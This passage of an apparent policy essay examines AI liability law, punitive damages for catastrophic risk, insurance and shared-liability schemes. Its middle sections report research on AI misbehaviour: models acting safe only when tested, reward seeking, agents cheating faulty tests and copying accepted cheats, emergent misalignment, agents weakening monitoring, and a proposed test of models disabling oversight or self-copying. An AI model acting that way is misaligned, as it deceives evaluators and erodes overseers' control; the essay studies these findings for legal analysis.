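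Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its break-in. A company is also exempt from liability if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover an escape from a laboratory during testing.

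### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which could have helped someone injured by a company that misused a non-defective AI system. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, would have presumed causation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that in February 2025 the Commission announced it expected to drop the plan, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Fault-based claims remain possible under national law, but without these shared rules to help claimants prove their case.

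The agent incidents of 2026 revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who is responsible when systems cause harm during testing, before commercial release. In the European Parliament on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development, which would close the gap for laboratory escapes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly regulates what companies do and doesn't help an injured person prove what caused her injury.

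### What developers should keep

An expert can't rerun a model that the developer has deleted or recover a setting that nobody recorded. The following records would let an investigator test most of the explanations the two sides are likely to offer.

| Record | Use in court |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, including later adaptations | Running the system again |
| System instructions, filters, permissions and randomness settings | Recreating the conditions of the incident |
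| Timed records of inputs, outputs, tool calls, tool results and approvals | Finding the harmful step and giving the replay the same information |
| Original, unedited reasoning | Comparing the stated reasons with the results of experiments |
| Copies of the model from before and after major training stages | Finding out when the behaviour appeared |
| Training data, or a precise record of what it contained | Testing whether particular data caused the behaviour |
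| All safety test results, including failures and abandoned tests | Showing what the developer could have foreseen |

Keeping the model itself is cheap. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, although it did not do so with lawsuits in mind. Keeping old models secure and maintaining software that can run them will cost more. For models that change often, a developer could save a copy with each release and log which version handled each request. It could also deposit digital fingerprints of its records with an outside body, so that a court could detect any later alteration.

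Logs are more awkward to keep because they contain users' private conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most of them on a schedule but keep any connected to a reported incident. When the EU AI Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems take effect, companies will have to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but under the Product Liability Directive a victim can generally sue for up to ten years after a product reaches the market. A company that deleted its logs after seven months might be able to say it had nothing left to disclose.

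## Can the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened be measured?

An expert can rerun a saved model to estimate how often it repeats something it has already done. To set Weil's punitive damages, a court would also have to estimate the expected uninsurable harm from something the model has never done, and the elasticity, which is how far preventing a smaller injury would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

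### Adding up the paths to catastrophe

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests starting with specific paths by which a model could cause a catastrophe. For each path, researchers would estimate the probability that the model is capable of it, the probability that the model would take it if capable, and the harm that would follow. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm from that path, and adding the results for all the paths gives the total. Here is an example with two paths and invented probabilities.

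| | Model helps terrorists start a pandemic | Model escapes control and kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is capable | 10% | 1% |
| Probability that it happens if the model is capable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Harm at $10 million a life | $10 trillion | $80 quadrillion |
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $80 billion |

The total is $81 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the path with the least evidence. If an expert put the chance of a capable model killing everyone at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the total would rise to $801 billion. At one in 100,000, it would fall to $9 billion. The patient in the clinical trial, who was due $2.4 billion when the expected harm was $80 billion, would get about $24 billion at the higher probability and $270 million at the lower one. Raising the pandemic probability tenfold would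 increase the total only to $90 billion, and lowering it tenfold would reduce the total only to $80.1 billion.

Weil calls the total a lower bound, because a model might also cause a catastrophe in a way that nobody listed. That holds only if the estimates for the listed paths are not too high. He also proposes that experts look for general warning signs, such as a model seeking power, resisting shutdown or colluding with other AI systems. These signs could reveal dangers that no scenario covers, but researchers have no agreed way to turn them into a probability.

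### Judging the risk as it looked beforehand

Under Weil's rule, evaluators estimate the risk of catastrophe as of the time the system was trained or deployed. A later accident makes it more likely that the system was badly misaligned, but less likely that this system will cause a catastrophe, since the company will probably withdraw it. Weil would have evaluators ignore both changes because the company knew about neither when it made its decision. They could still use the accident to choose which paths to catastrophe to study.

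Raising the estimate after an accident could also charge the company twice for the same thing. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being badly misaligned. If it is, it will certainly injure some patients, and it has a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. If it isn't, it will do no harm. Before any accident, the chance of extinction is therefore one in a million. A court that divides by the expected compensable harm already makes the awards 100 times larger, to allow for the 99% chance that there would have been no accident and no lawsuit. If the court also raised its estimate of the extinction risk to one in 10,000 because the accident had revealed the misalignment, it would make the awards 100 times larger again. Under Weil's simpler version, which divides by the actual harm, raising the estimate would happen to make up for the missing adjustment, so a court could reasonably do one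 or the other, but not both.

Jurors who know that a disaster happened may find it hard to ignore that when judging whether someone should have guarded against it. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of people deciding in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, while 57% of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to pay for it.

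Weil is not entirely consistent on hindsight. In a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, he counts what juries learn from a failure as an advantage. On AXRP, he said more cautiously that juries shouldn't read too much into the failure beyond what it reveals about the developer's knowledge. This narrower position is compatible with the rule against hindsight. If the agent deceived patients whenever recruitment fell behind, the jury can take that into account if a week of testing would have exposed the problem, but not if no test available at the time would have found it.

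### How far apart are the experts?

Forecasts of human extinction differ so much that two honest witnesses could disagree by a factor of ten. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their forecasts hardly converged. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, answered at least 10%. Both exercises predate the models and incidents of 2026, so the numbers may have changed, but there is little reason to think the disagreement has gone away.

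These forecasts also estimate the chance that AI in general will cause extinction, while a court, as Weil pointed out on AXRP, needs the risk that one developer should have seen in one system. If an expert divided the tournament forecasts equally among 1,000 frontier models, the AI experts' 3% would become 30 in a million for each model, an expected harm of $2.4 trillion, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 3.8 in a million, or about $300 billion. But nobody knows how many such models there will be, and the risk is unlikely to be spread equally. Most of it may come from systems far more capable than the one in court.

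### What a biology experiment can add

Experiments can reduce the uncertainty about some inputs to a risk estimate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

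Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it), and they were more likely to reach each of 21 steps out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

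So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose beginners without AI posed $1 billion of expected harm, and AI changed their chance of a successful attack in the same proportion. Expected harm would rise by about $420 million at the best estimate and $1.62 billion at the top of the range, but fall by $260 million at the bottom. The range is wide, but an expert who used it would at least have experimental evidence for it.

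The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well out of date, and it didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists. A developer that released a model that summer couldn't have known the results, which appeared in February 2026. The victims' lawyers could still argue that a company with billions of dollars should have run a similar trial before the release.

### What a company's own threshold shows

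When Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards to new models in mid-2025, they had even less evidence about the same danger. The trial's results don't show that they were wrong to do so. A company might reasonably take that precaution whether it thought the chance that the model was dangerous was 50% or only 5%, so a jury can't infer a probability from the decision.

The decision to add safeguards is better evidence of what the company knew. A developer that has announced extra safeguards against biological weapons can't say it never considered the possibility. If its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI reported of one model in June 2026, the probability that the model has the abilities the threshold describes is close to 1. The dispute is then about how many people would misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them. Companies could help by publishing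 the probabilities behind their decisions, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it.

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

The probability that a capable model would take a catastrophic path is harder to estimate, because testing can't directly detect very rare behaviour. Suppose a model will have a million opportunities to escape, and a developer wants to show that the chance that it ever escapes is below one in 10,000. The chance on each occasion would have to be below one in ten billion. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would need about 30 billion tests without an escape. Experts therefore have to infer the risk from more common behaviour, such as lying to a supervisor, and from what they know about how the model was trained.

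Even a very large number of tests would mislead if the model behaved differently in them than in real use. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in four controlled environments, where language models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, a model's ordinary scores stayed the same or improved while the hidden shortcut became more common.

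A model may also behave well because it is aiming for a high grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. A court therefore shouldn't assume that this kind of training always makes a model seek reward, and an expert would have to test the model in the case.

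Tests of a single agent can also miss how agents behave in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents built on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they worked in teams and saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. An expert who had tested only single agents would have underestimated the cheating rate in these teams by a factor of 13. The same error on the extinction path would be more than enough to reduce a total of $801 billion to $81 billion. The size of the error depends on the model, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where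 it could see an accepted cheat.

### Does fixing a small failure reduce the large risk?

Weil expects that a company trying to prevent ordinary injuries will usually make a catastrophe less likely too. Elasticity measures the size of this effect. His formula divides the elasticity for each injury by the average, so an error that doubled all the elasticities would cancel out. A court would therefore need to know only how closely each injury is connected to the catastrophic risk compared with the others.

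The same injury can have several elasticities, depending on which precaution the company takes. Suppose the developer of the clinical trial agent could halve the harm to patients either by having a nurse approve each enrolment or by training the agent to be more honest. Nurse approval might cut the risk of extinction by 1%, which gives an elasticity of 0.02, while the training might cut it by 30%, which gives 0.6. By Weil's reasoning, the relevant elasticity is the one for the precautions that companies would tend to choose, which will often be the cheapest. If they choose nurse approval, the elasticity is close to zero, even though the agent's dishonesty is the kind of failure that worries safety researchers.

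Some of the most relevant evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o became hostile on unrelated questions after it learned to write insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, and that weaker models showed almost no effect. Training a model on lists of numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, also produced the effect. The effect was strongest when a question had the same format as the training examples.

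Other researchers have found the effect less consistently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They ran the experiment twice, and only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times. The models usually learned the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared, so the researchers could avoid the misbehaviour by stopping training early, while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because a model they studied kept improving at the task after it became misaligned.

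Schreiber and Goldstein's result matters for elasticity because it shows that a model can write insecure code without the wider misalignment. A developer might therefore be able to remove the wider problem without fixing the code. The result suggests that the two problems can be separated, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer fixed only the code.

Researchers can partly predict where the misbehaviour will spread. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the harmful training examples. They then trained the model and scored its answers. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,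 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. An expert might use a similar measure to rank injuries by how closely they resemble a path to catastrophe, but someone would still have to show that this similarity tracked elasticity.

### What happens when researchers repair a model

The closest thing to a measured elasticity is in an appendix to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). The researchers trained a Llama model on risky financial advice, after which 40.7% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then tried to make the model more honest with two versions of activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity. Its honesty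 score rose to 79.4% with one version and 74.6% with the other, both above the original 56.3%, but the share of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

If everything short of a perfect honesty score counts as dishonesty, a rough calculation shows that the first version cut dishonesty by 62% and misaligned answers by 41%, a ratio of about 0.66. The second cut them by 53% and 49%, a ratio of about 0.93. Those figures are encouraging for Weil, but giving a misaligned answer is very different from causing a catastrophe. The researchers had also created the fault themselves, and one that developed during ordinary training might be harder to repair.

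Good behaviour taught in some situations may also spread to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The models improved on more than 80% of the over 50 alignment benchmarks tested. After an accident, a company would probably reduce the larger risk more with this kind of broad training than by only blocking the particular failure.

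A repair can also make a model worse. Li and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that pattern from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the copy became more misaligned. If a repair increased a catastrophic risk in the same way, the elasticity would be negative, and Weil's formula would give the injured person a negative award. A court would presumably set that award to zero, but the court would then have to adjust everyone else's share.

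### How bad habits spread

Vaid's experiments also tested whether cheating carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, so most of the difference disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

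Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. A company that catches one agent's misconduct may need to tell the other agents about it, or remove it from their shared records, before correcting that agent does much to reduce misconduct across the system. But all these agents were writing code, so the experiments can't show whether less cheating would mean less danger from a more ambitious system.

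Elasticity also depends on whether different failures have a common cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for separately measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

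Suppose a model trains for equal time in ten environments. A trick that works in only one earns extra reward a tenth of the time, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all ten. If such a habit caused both a small injury and a catastrophic risk, removing it would reduce both, and the elasticity would be high. If the developer only trained the model not to repeat the injury, the habit might remain. The framework could help researchers find out whether a repair removed the habit or only stopped the injury, but it doesn't measure the repair's effect on the risk of catastrophe.

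### An experiment to measure elasticity

None of these studies measures elasticity in Weil's sense, because none measures the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers can't observe that risk directly, but they could measure more serious misbehaviour in a sealed environment. They could start with a model that sometimes deceives patients in a simulated clinical trial and check how often it disables its monitoring or copies itself to another computer when it has the chance.

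They would then apply several repairs that a company might realistically choose, each strong enough to halve the deception, and rerun both sets of tests. The table shows what they might find.

| Repair | Runs with deception | Runs with serious misbehaviour | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.0% | – |
| Human approval of each enrolment | 5% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Training against this deception | 5% | 1.8% | 0.2 |
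| Broad honesty training | 5% | 1.4% | 0.6 |
| Training that teaches the model to hide its aims | 5% | 2.2% | −0.2 |

With the usual statistical standards, detecting an elasticity of 0.6 in this example would take about 7,300 runs of the serious tests for each version of the model. Smaller elasticities would need many more. The researchers should choose the tests before seeing the results, include teams of agents as well as single ones, and check whether the repairs had only taught the model to recognise a test. They should also repeat the experiment on several models, since emergent misalignment varied so much between models.

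The results would not establish how closely an AI system copying itself in a sealed environment is related to one causing a catastrophe, so experts would still have to argue about that. But a court could at least tell whether a particular repair did more than prevent the original injury, which nobody can do with the present evidence.

### Could a jury use these figures?

Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, worried that juries might ignore a formula and choose a figure that felt right, or simply punish the richer side. Weil replied that juries already put a dollar value on pain and suffering based on little more than expert testimony.

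Weil's condition that juries shouldn't err consistently in one direction is harder to meet when errors are this large. Suppose the correct figure is $80 billion. One jury sets it ten times too high, at $800 billion, and another ten times too low, at $8 billion. The average is $404 billion, about five times the correct figure, even though both juries were off by the same factor. If the company could pay no more than $100 billion, the average payment would be $54 billion, which is too low. Weil's tolerance for error therefore depends on the errors being fairly small or balancing out in dollars.

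Weil's stronger reply is that regulators need an estimate of the same risk, and he extends the point to subsidies and philanthropy. A government that does nothing also relies on an estimate, because it has assumed that the risk is too small to justify acting.

But some policies need a much more accurate estimate than others. Suppose a test costs $10 million and cuts the expected harm by 1%. The government should require it whether that harm is $8 billion or $800 billion, because even at the lower figure the test is worth $80 million. The award Weil proposes, however, would be 100 times as large at the higher figure. His reply shows that courts aren't the only ones who have to guess, but not that they should base a payment of billions of dollars on the guess.

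A legislature could reduce the variation between juries by having an expert panel publish an annual range of risk estimates for each class of model. The jury would use the range in force when the company released its model, and decide only how much the company's precautions had raised or lowered the risk. The panel's members would still disagree about the risk of extinction, but they would do so before anyone knew which company would be in court.

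## Can developers pay for the harm they might cause?

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $1 billion. A developer that can pay at most $300 billion has an expected liability of only $300 million, even if every victim sues and wins. If a $500 million precaution would remove the risk, taking it would be a net benefit to society, but the developer would save money by refusing, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

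The problem also distorts which precautions a developer chooses. A safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would be worth $500 million to society and $150 million to the developer. An emergency plan that cut the loss from $1 trillion to $400 billion would be worth $600 million to society and nothing to the developer, which would lose its $300 billion either way.

### Limited liability and bankruptcy

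Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they invested but not their homes or savings. It lets companies raise money from strangers, but it also lets owners collect all the profit from a risky project while bearing only part of the loss. A company can reduce its share of the loss further by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

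In bankruptcy, lenders with collateral generally get paid first, and injured people share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Drawing on Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its first public sale of shares, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppose a catastrophe left victims with $1 trillion in claims, and suppliers could claim $200 billion for broken contracts. If the company still had the $131 billion and no creditor had priority, each would get about 11 cents per dollar owed.

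A high market value doesn't guarantee that a developer could pay more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that AI start-ups own mostly software and know-how, and that their Californian staff are free to join a competitor. Much of a start-up's value could disappear in the week after a disaster, when victims would need compensation.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability but many start-ups could not. He considers inability to pay less important than the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but a $1 trillion loss would have exceeded the net assets of every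 company he examined.

### What compulsory insurance would change

Insurance increases the money available to compensate victims and makes the developer pay for some of the risk in advance. The table uses the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. It assumes that the developer must buy $20 billion of cover, which pays out only after the developer's own money runs out, and that the premium equals the insurer's expected loss.

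| What the developer can pay itself | Expected cost without insurance | Expected cost with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $21 million |
| $131 billion | $131 million | $151 million |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $320 million |

The requirement would greatly change the smallest company's incentives but barely affect the largest's. All three would still bear far less than the $1 billion expected cost to society. Trout thinks commercial insurers won't cover much more than $20 billion for one company. He puts the financial reserves of all US property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of them. He has suggested elsewhere that the government could insure larger disasters and charge each developer according to its risk. Premiums for extinction risk would really be a tax, since nobody would be left to collect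 a payout.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their operations, refusing to cover those who are too risky and charging careful ones less. In studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for catastrophic pollution tended to reduce harm. One explanation is that a single enormous claim could bankrupt the insurer, so it has good reason to inspect.

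Evaluations could help set how much insurance a developer must buy and what it costs. A legislature might require more cover for a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and the insurer could then adjust the premium for the developer's safeguards. Suppose the insurer thinks a $10 billion policy has a 0.5% annual chance of paying out in full. The premium would be $50 million before expenses. If tests convinced the insurer that better filters would cut the chance to 0.2%, the premium would fall to $20 million, which would give the developer a reason to spend $15 million a year on the filters. The tests would have to be reliable, however, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised an evaluation could earn its developer an undeserved discount.

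An insurer could also make cover conditional on precautions, such as keeping safety monitoring switched on. But an AI agent that injured someone might also have broken that condition by tampering with the monitoring, which could leave the victim unpaid. OpenAI has already disclosed agents that weakened its monitoring. British motor insurers must often pay an injured person even when the driver broke the policy's terms, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. A compulsory scheme for AI would need a similar rule.

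Trout wants a law that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Members of a mutual have reason to watch one another because they share the losses. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. A sole insurer would also keep the benefit of any safety research it funded, because it would have no competitors to copy the results. But under a negligence rule it might prefer not to discover better precautions, since these could raise the standard of care for all its customers. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability.

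### What insurers covered in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had secured at most $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to the Financial Times report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. One person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The loss in the example above is more than 600 times the size of that settlement.

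Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay $100 million on average and rarely more than $200 million. If the businesses all use the same model and would all be hit by the same fault, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

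In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Insurance Journal (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley wrote for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes.

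Nobody knew in July how many insurers would adopt these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers might charge extra for AI risks to avoid losing customers. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

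A policy that doesn't mention AI can help the policyholder, because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour. An AI exclusion may also be hard to apply. EconoFact gives the example of a cyberattack in which nobody can prove whether the attacker used AI. But Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many catastrophes, whether or not they mentioned AI.

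Some insurers now sell policies written specifically for AI. The law firm Fenwick compares this to the history of cyber insurance. General policies first covered hacking losses that insurers had not meant to cover, then insurers excluded those losses and later sold separate coverage for them. The comparison is encouraging for ordinary losses but less so for catastrophes, since most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude the worst events.

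Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover someone else's losses. Anyone holding such a promise could compete with injured people for the same money.

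Anthropic stated in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. But a victim's lawyer could quote the same sentence to show that Anthropic had foreseen the danger.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

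The nuclear power industry once had the same problem. Insurers would not adequately cover the first commercial reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065. The U.S. Code (2018) requires operators of large reactors to carry private insurance and to join a plan that charges them further premiums after a serious accident.

The private insurance currently provides $500 million for each site. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, every reactor in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million towards any damage above that amount, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors, this could raise up to about $15 billion. A court can approve a 5% surcharge, which would bring the total to more than $16 billion. If that isn't enough, Congress must consider what else to do,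 but the Act doesn't promise victims any particular sum.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the contributions from other reactors as industry self-insurance. The operators don't pay this money until an accident happens, so the government makes them prove each year that they could, for example with a letter of credit or evidence of enough cash flow. If an operator defaults, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, take a legal claim over its property and suspend its licence. Victims might still have to wait, because the Code of Federal Regulations limits each reactor's contribution to about $24.7 million a year for one accident. At that rate, collecting the full $15 billion could take more than six years.

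The system worked quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. A disaster like Fukushima would cost far more. Japan's government has estimated Fukushima's cost at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues observe that a cap on liability does not limit the damage itself.

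The Act is probably better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10,000 annual chance of an accident that costs the public $15.5 billion. The expected damage is $1.55 million a year. The operator would itself contribute $158 million after an accident, so its expected cost is only $15,800 a year, plus its insurance premium. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, which is small compared with the cost of running a power station.

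The private insurance gives operators some reason to be careful. The sole provider, American Nuclear Insurers, sets a single $500 million limit for the whole life of each site's policy. Trout reports that the insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Operators also know that an accident would destroy an expensive reactor and that the Commission could close them down. An AI developer might still have its model and data centres after a catastrophe, and no American regulator yet has comparable power over it. Copying the nuclear scheme without the regulation would therefore leave out much of what keeps reactors safe.

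A fund that charges everyone the same rate deters even less. Trout's example is the US oil spill fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. A careful company pays the same rate as a careless one, so he thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the companies developing frontier AI jointly pay for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't cover. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, based the idea on state insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurer fails, the association in each state pays the failed company's customers, up to a limit, and collects the money from other insurers licensed there.

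Suppose one developer causes the $1 trillion loss and pays its $300 billion. Four rivals would owe the remaining $700 billion. Friedman would divide it according to how risky each company was, using figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the riskiest rival would owe $280 billion and the least risky $70 billion. Some rivals couldn't pay their shares either, so one disaster might bankrupt several companies and still leave victims without full compensation.

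The more important effect would be on rivals' behavior before any disaster. If all the rivals could pay, the 0.1% risk would cost the largest one an expected $280 million, giving it a reason to check what the first developer was doing, offer it safety tools or press it to accept an outside audit. Friedman expects companies to form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have, and to charge riskier members more. The nuclear industry's experience gives some support for this. After Three Mile Island, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though they also feared that another accident would turn the public against every reactor.

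Free riding could weaken these efforts. For example, a $600 million safety tool that removed the whole risk would save the five companies $1 billion in total. But it would save the developer only $300 million and no rival more than $280 million, so none would buy it alone. Each would also prefer the others to pay. To share the cost, they would need an agreement and probably access to information that competitors normally hide from one another.

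Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal. A broad exemption could let companies use safety as an excuse to delay products, fix prices or keep out newcomers. The exemption could instead cover only named activities, such as sharing test results, and require companies to publish their agreements.

Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but the formula bases each company's share on computing power, model size and revenue, none of which would fall if the company doubled its safety testing. Including results from good safety evaluations could improve the formula, but it would also give companies a stronger motive to train their models to pass those evaluations.

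Small companies could suffer most. A start-up responsible for 1% of the residual bill would owe $7 billion for an accident it did nothing to cause. If small companies were exempt from paying but their accidents were still covered, larger rivals would be insuring them for free. It might be better to base the exemption on a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a start-up would pay nothing unless it built a model that could cause a catastrophe.

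Guaranty associations appear to create moral hazard. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that American insurers owned by shareholders held riskier investments after their states created guaranty funds. One likely reason is that customers no longer worried much about whether their insurer would fail, so they put less pressure on it to be careful. The people AI developers might harm are mostly strangers who never had that influence, so a similar fund might have a smaller effect on developers.

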